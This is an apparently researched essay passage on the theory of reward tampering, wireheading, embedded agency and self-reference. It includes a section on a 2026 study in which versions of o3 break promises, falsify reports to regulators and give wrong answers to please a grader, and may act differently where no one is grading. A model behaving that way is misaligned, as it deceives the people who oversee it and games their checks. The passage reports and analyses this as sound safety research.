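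To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter have the agent make two predictions for each state it might reach. Its model of the world predicts the reward it will see, and its beliefs about utility functions predict the reward an honest judge would give. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree. After the tampering, the chess player is sure to see a reward of 1, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that an honest judge would award 1 for a loss, so it may not tamper. Without the tampering, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers to keep the game level. In the drinks example, the same test would forbid steering, because the agent would be certain to hear "coffee", while an operator left alone would be equally likely to say "tea".

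Everitt and Hutter prove that every permitted action satisfies a version of Armstrong's first condition, and that the agent therefore has no incentive to tamper. Designers do not have to list the kinds of tampering. In a toy simulation with 20 states and ten candidate functions, a reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent could usually choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

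The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, whereas a real agent would learn over many steps. It also requires the two predictions to agree wherever nobody has tampered, and Everitt and Hutter only sketch how designers might ensure this. If the pool contains a function that values a high displayed reward for its own sake, that function fits the evidence whether or not the agent has tampered. An agent that gives this function enough weight will tamper.

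### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard tried to remove the temptation by changing what the utility function measures. The agent infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model's state. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he is content if he believes they are resting in the kitchen, because he cares about the dogs rather than the sight of them. He would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they were.

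His main example is a world with three hidden on-off variables that follow a repeating pattern, except that one of them has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and gets utility for matching the third. It can replace what it sees with anything it likes, as with a delusion box. But it would then miss the next error in the pattern and guess the unseen variable less accurately, so it leaves its observations alone.

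Hibbard showed this for two simple examples but did not prove it for a general class of agents. The argument also assumes that the world involves chance. Otherwise, an agent that has learned the pattern no longer needs to look, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. Designers must also describe what matters before the agent has a model, in terms such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must find something in its model that fits the description. Everitt and Hutter point out that a function of the world's state can still reward tampering, because the sensors are part of the world. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepted that the agent needs an accurate model. He added that an agent without one has simpler problems, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

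Describing what people value is much harder than describing John Smith's health. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which won the Turing Prize at AGI-12, proposes learning those values in two stages. The first-stage agent only watches while many separate surrogate agents talk to people and act in the world. It then reports the most probable model of everything it has seen, including each person's values. Hibbard proves that it has no reason to do anything else. Its observations are complete before it reports, so the report cannot change them, and the agent does not predict how people will use the report.

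The second-stage agent acts. It evaluates a possible future by showing an interactive simulation of it to its model of each person and asking for a rating from 0 to 1. It averages the ratings after adjusting them so that improving a bad life counts for more than improving a good one. The models represent people as they were when the second agent started. If the agent used their future values, it could raise its score by changing people to be easier to please, which is the steering problem again. Hibbard also fixes the list of people at the start, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easily satisfied.

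Because fixed values go out of date, Hibbard suggests that the agent relearn them periodically, though he admits that this brings its own risks. He doesn't prove that the agent is safe in general, but he argues that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that future almost the lowest possible rating. His argument holds only if the models of people are accurate and their ratings of a simulated future match what they would think of the real one. The first stage also relies on surrogates that are safe and as capable as people, so it can't begin until a good deal of safe AI already exists.

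Hibbard writes in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) that his paper has been largely forgotten, and claims that *Human Compatible*, a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, partly vindicates it. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard matches each principle to a part of his design, and concedes that he failed to cite existing research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions.

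Hibbard's proposal differs most from Russell's on uncertainty. Hibbard's second agent starts to act only after the first has settled on a single most probable model. Russell wants the machine to remain uncertain while it acts, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. Dewey's value learner is closer to Russell's proposal because it keeps all its candidate utility functions.

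### Do systems trained on reward want reward?

All these proposals assume that designers write the agent's goal into a formula. Developers of current systems instead use reward to train a neural network, which may end up with some other goal or with none. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against expecting this kind of training to produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself.

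In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not involve any idea of reward. In one well-known experiment, a game-playing agent received reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of pursuing the coin or the reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world.

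The objection challenges the inference from AIXI to trained systems. It does not affect Dewey's mathematics, since AIXI maximizes reward by definition. Only experiments can settle whether the inference holds. Asking a model about its goals, or even telling it what earns reward and observing its behavior, is not enough, because a model that recognizes a test may behave as it predicts the testers would like.

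Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had safety training, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite; in the other's, the preferences were swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows what the grader rewards or what the leadership wants.

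One test makes the model choose between honesty and finishing a programming task. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish the task without it. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
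| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also covers harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, though the growth was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets. The model's choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

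As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests when trained by Redwood Research, another safety organisation. On one style choice, this model shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks.

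These results count against a broad reading of Turner's argument, because training on reward made a model more responsive to its beliefs about reward. They do not show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's strict sense, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. One transcript, however, fits Turner's definition. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray piece of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, but in tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in about 40 per cent of cases.

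A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves well whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish it from a model that shares the developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues warn that training away a grader-satisfying model's bad behaviour may only teach it what graders reward in those situations, and that it could still behave differently where it predicts that nobody is grading.

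## Can an agent be defined as part of its world, and did this work shape MIRI's workshops?

The environment could rewrite the programs of Ring and Orseau's 2011 agents, but it did not alter their record of the past. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), one of their two papers at AGI-12, Ring and Orseau instead kept the agent's program safe and made its memory part of the environment. The environment rewrites the entire memory at every step and can put anything there.

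### False memories

A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory. One way it can check its memory is to work out what it would have done after each recorded observation and compare that with the recorded action. A mismatch proves that the memory is false, but a false memory can also pass the check. For example, an environment could let the agent run for ten steps, delete the last five from its memory, change the last remaining observation and carry on from there. Every recorded action would still be one that the agent would have taken.

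A reliable clock would expose such deletions, because the memory would contain too few steps. But Orseau and Ring argue that it would not protect a reinforcement learner or a prediction-seeker from a forged memory of the right length. In some environments, both agents settle into behaviour that a program can predict. The environment could then prepare two pasts, one all 0s and one all 1s, add to each the actions the agent would have taken, and switch between them forever. Encryption would not always help, since in some environments the agent cannot write to its own memory.

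The knowledge-seeker is harder to fool because no program can always predict its next action. If one could, two environments might respond alike to the predicted action and differently to all others, and the agent would never discover which one it was in. That would contradict Orseau's earlier proof that the agent eventually behaves optimally by its own standard. An environment that cannot predict the agent's actions cannot keep forging them, so it can alter the agent's memory only a limited number of times before the agent can tell. Orseau and Ring admit that this argument has a gap because they have not ruled out some mechanical way of turning a true history into a false but consistent one.

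They also prove that in some environments every deterministic reinforcement learner does worse than one that acts at random. Imagine an agent with two buttons. The environment notes which button the agent presses at the second step. From then on, that button pays 0 and the other pays 1. After every payment of 0, the environment resets the memory to what it was at the second step. A deterministic agent therefore presses the same button for ever and earns nothing, while an agent that tosses a coin earns 0.5 per step on average. With ten buttons, random pressing would earn 0.9, since only one button pays nothing. (The paper's formula gives 0.1, a slip that does not affect the theorem.)

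The agent needs true randomness, because a pseudorandom number generator must store its place in the sequence, and the environment would reset that too. A deterministic agent with a clock that the environment couldn't alter could press one button at the second step and the other at every later step, so the theorem applies only to an agent with no protected memory.

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask which environments would have produced that memory. The answer depends on what the agent did earlier, which depends on what it remembered then, and so on without end. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by treating every sequence of past actions as equally likely. Suppose the memory is a string of twenty 1s. An environment that records the agent's actions, each a 0 or a 1, would produce that string for only one of about a million sequences. An environment that always writes 1s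 would produce it for all of them, so the string is much better evidence for the second environment. Orseau and Ring suspected there might be no perfect way to assign such probabilities.

Their earlier papers had suggested that ideal agents would be hard to control, and they also thought that giving an agent false memories might be an effective way to change its behaviour. But attackers could use the same method. Orseau told Muehlhauser that future AGIs would probably face a gigantic number of attempts to break in and modify them.

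### Putting the whole agent into the world

The companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), starts from two earlier definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg's definition scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI gets the highest score because the definition ignores the limits of real computers. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" defines the ideal agent as the best program that a particular machine can run in the time available. Both definitions treat the agent as separate from its environment.

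Orseau and Ring make the agent part of its world in two steps. First, they add the agent's memory to their 2011 model, in which the environment could already rewrite the agent's program but an outside computer ran it. The agent can now predict, for example, that people will update its program, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. But no reinforcement learner can match every other one in every environment, because for any agent, some environment always gives a reward of 0 to that agent's code and 1 to any other.

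In the second step, they remove the outside computer, so that the environment itself computes the agent. The agent then gets only as much computing time as the world provides. Let *s*₁ be the initial contents of the agent's memory, including its program, and *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on the later contents. The value of a sequence of contents is

v(s₁…sₜ) = Σₛ ρ(s | s₁…sₜ) · [w · u(s₁…sₜs) + v(s₁…sₜs)]

As before, ρ is a probability, *u* is utility and *w* sets how much a step counts. The formula averages over everything that might come next, adding the utility of that step to the value of what follows. The best agent is the *s*₁ of at most *l* bits with the highest value.

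Unlike Orseau and Ring's 2011 equations, this one has no term for the agent's best next action. The programmers make the only choice, *s*₁, before the program starts, and the world then runs from there. The limit *l* is the number of bits they are prepared to write. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent can grow later.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. The designer sets the starting states of the cells in a square region of the grid, and the cells outside it may start in any state. One pattern inside the region is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter from outside and destroy it.

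Suppose one starting square builds a wall that protects the heart for 1,000 steps if few gliders come, but only 10 if many do. Another moves the heart out of the way and keeps it intact for 600 steps in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, the wall preserves the heart for 505 steps on average, so the second is the better agent. No part of it has to represent the utility function. It may drift far from its original square, and then no clear line separates the agent from the rest of the grid.

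The definition does not by itself prevent the self-delusion of the 2011 agents. If the utility function depends only on the agent's memory, the best starting program may be one that fills the memory with whatever the function scores highly. Orseau and Ring allow the function to depend on the entire environment instead. But the designers must then specify what they want from all of it, a task Dewey hoped a value learner would take over.

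### A target without a route to it

The equation specifies the best program but gives no method for finding it. Testing every program of up to *l* bits is infeasible for any useful *l*, and Orseau and Ring admit that people know far too little about ρ, the term for the universe they live in. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the framework was meant to be realistic rather than to make theorems easy to prove. If it was hard to use, Orseau said, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". Some thought the framework too general to capture what an agent is. Orseau answered that a capable machine might copy and divide itself among many computers, and nobody could then identify it as a single thing with inputs and outputs.

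Orseau still accepted the usual model in some cases. An agent that assumes it is outside the world can predict that a falling anvil would crush its sensors and end its rewards. The model fails only when something can change how the agent computes.

The reply defends the definition's accuracy well, but a theory also has to support conclusions, and this one supports few. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that space-time embedding seems to capture every problem of being part of the world. They doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Hutter's opinion carries some weight here, since Hutter created AIXI, the model that Orseau and Ring set out to replace.

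Wyeth and Hutter prefer to keep more of AIXI. The most direct change is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They prove that such an agent may fail to learn even a trivial world, in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. But an adversary chooses the actions in their proof, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. A standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic world.

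A more developed version deals with the fact that AIXI considers only worlds that are easier to compute than AIXI itself, so it cannot consider a world that contains an exact copy of it. In 2015, MIRI researchers avoided this problem by using a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a real program could approximate it more closely the longer it ran. Its serious limitation is that the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

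Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), again including Hutter, use the same device in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* for agents that predict one another. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The theory shows what an agent gains by including itself in its predictions, but it assumes ideal agents with unlimited computing power, which Orseau and Ring had ruled out.

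### MIRI's first workshop and Löb's theorem

At about the same time, MIRI began its own work on agents that reason about themselves. According to MIRI (2013), its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection ran from 11 to 18 November 2012 and had four participants: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google.

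The participants' main result was that a formal system can come close to defining truth for its own statements if it gives them probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can define truth for its own statements, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the new result a "loophole" in his theorem. MIRI hoped that a similar approach might work around Löb's theorem, but nobody had yet tried it.

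Löb's theorem is an obstacle for a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the old one must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every P could therefore prove anything, including that every possible action is safe. This means the machine cannot in general trust a successor that uses the same proof system, even an exact copy.

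Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very like themselves, as one tile follows another in a pattern. According to the draft's announcement, the two of them did the research and refined it at the workshops of November 2012 and April 2013.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses an example to show that simply adding an assumption of trust leads to bad decisions. An agent wants a button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave everything, including its own program, as it is. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later, so waiting seems safe. Every later version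 reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. If the agent instead uses ordinary set theory, without this assumption, it cannot justify waiting and so presses the button. But it also cannot justify rewriting itself in obviously harmless ways.

Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. The simpler one is a series of proof systems in which each trusts only the one below it, so an agent that starts at the seventh level can rewrite itself seven times. The better one uses an endless series. Each system trusts the next, but only about claims that a program could check one moment at a time, such as the claim that the machine never destroys the world. An agent of this kind can rewrite itself indefinitely. The first workshop had suggested using probabilities, but that was not enough. A system that Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid Löb's theorem had almost the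 same problem as the agent with the button.

The obstacle may matter less for agents that do not rely on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason by probability. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties over time.

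None of this affects Orseau and Ring's definition, because it ranks programs by the results they would produce, as if from outside the world, and nothing in it has to prove anything about itself. Orseau and Ring say that the best program will deal with self-reference only as far as is useful. But the definition avoids the problem only because it leaves out the search for that program, which has to be done from inside the world. A machine choosing its own next version has to judge programs at least as capable as itself, and Löb's theorem applies as soon as it tries to do this by proof.

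### Did the conference papers influence MIRI?

MIRI's first workshop ended 20 days before AGI-12 opened, so the conference cannot have prompted it. AGI-11 took place 15 months before the workshop, and MIRI certainly knew some of its papers. In his paper on value learning, Dewey listed MIRI as his affiliation and thanked Yudkowsky for help with the ideas. This is better evidence that MIRI influenced the conference than that the conference influenced MIRI.

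In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, published in the year of the workshop, MIRI staff members Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm also cited Dewey's paper and Ring and Orseau's paper on delusion. They used these papers to support the claims that a reinforcement learner may take over its own reward function and that it cannot have goals about the state of the world. They also criticized Legg's definition of intelligence for ignoring that an agent computes inside a physical world, where resources are limited and computation uses them. MIRI therefore already shared Orseau and Ring's main complaint before AGI-12.

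The workshop addressed a different problem from the one in Ring and Orseau's 2011 papers. Ring and Orseau studied what an agent will do, given what it values, when it can change its inputs or its program. The workshop participants studied how a system can reason about its own reasoning, and their central idea came from Christiano. MIRI's account of the meeting describes the results entirely in terms of logic and set theory and does not mention the AGI conferences. The citations also show no influence in the other direction, since Orseau and Ring's two 2012 papers cite no work by MIRI. The two groups did share sources, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. These shared sources are enough to explain why both groups were interested in self-modification.

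The second workshop, in April 2013, had closer personal links to Oxford. MIRI lists eight additional participants, including Dewey and Armstrong, who had both helped with AGI-Impacts four months earlier. The agenda was still obstacles to self-reference and decision methods for agents that reason about themselves, so the new participants joined an existing programme.

Clear evidence of influence dates from 2014, when Fallenstein and Soares, both at MIRI, took the phrase "space-time embedded intelligence" from Orseau and Ring for the title of a paper and began from their definition. They valued the definition because it treats an agent's future versions as an ordinary part of the environment, so the agent can use the same tools to compare a complete redesign with no change. They simplified the model to a single observation and a single action, then showed that Löb's theorem creates a problem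 for an agent that reasons this way. Orseau co-edited the AGI-14 proceedings in which the paper appeared.

In the same year, the two released Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect one another's programs and take one another apart. They built it partly to compare existing models of agents that are part of their world, and named Orseau and Ring's model and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents as examples. By then MIRI had been working on self-reference for well over a year, and AGI-12 gave it a formal setting for this existing problem.

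MIRI later made that setting a research subject of its own. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys why good reasoning is hard to formalize for an agent inside its environment. Such an agent must use models small enough to fit in the world they describe, and must reason about itself as another physical thing. Meulemans and colleagues cite this survey for the idea of embedded agency.
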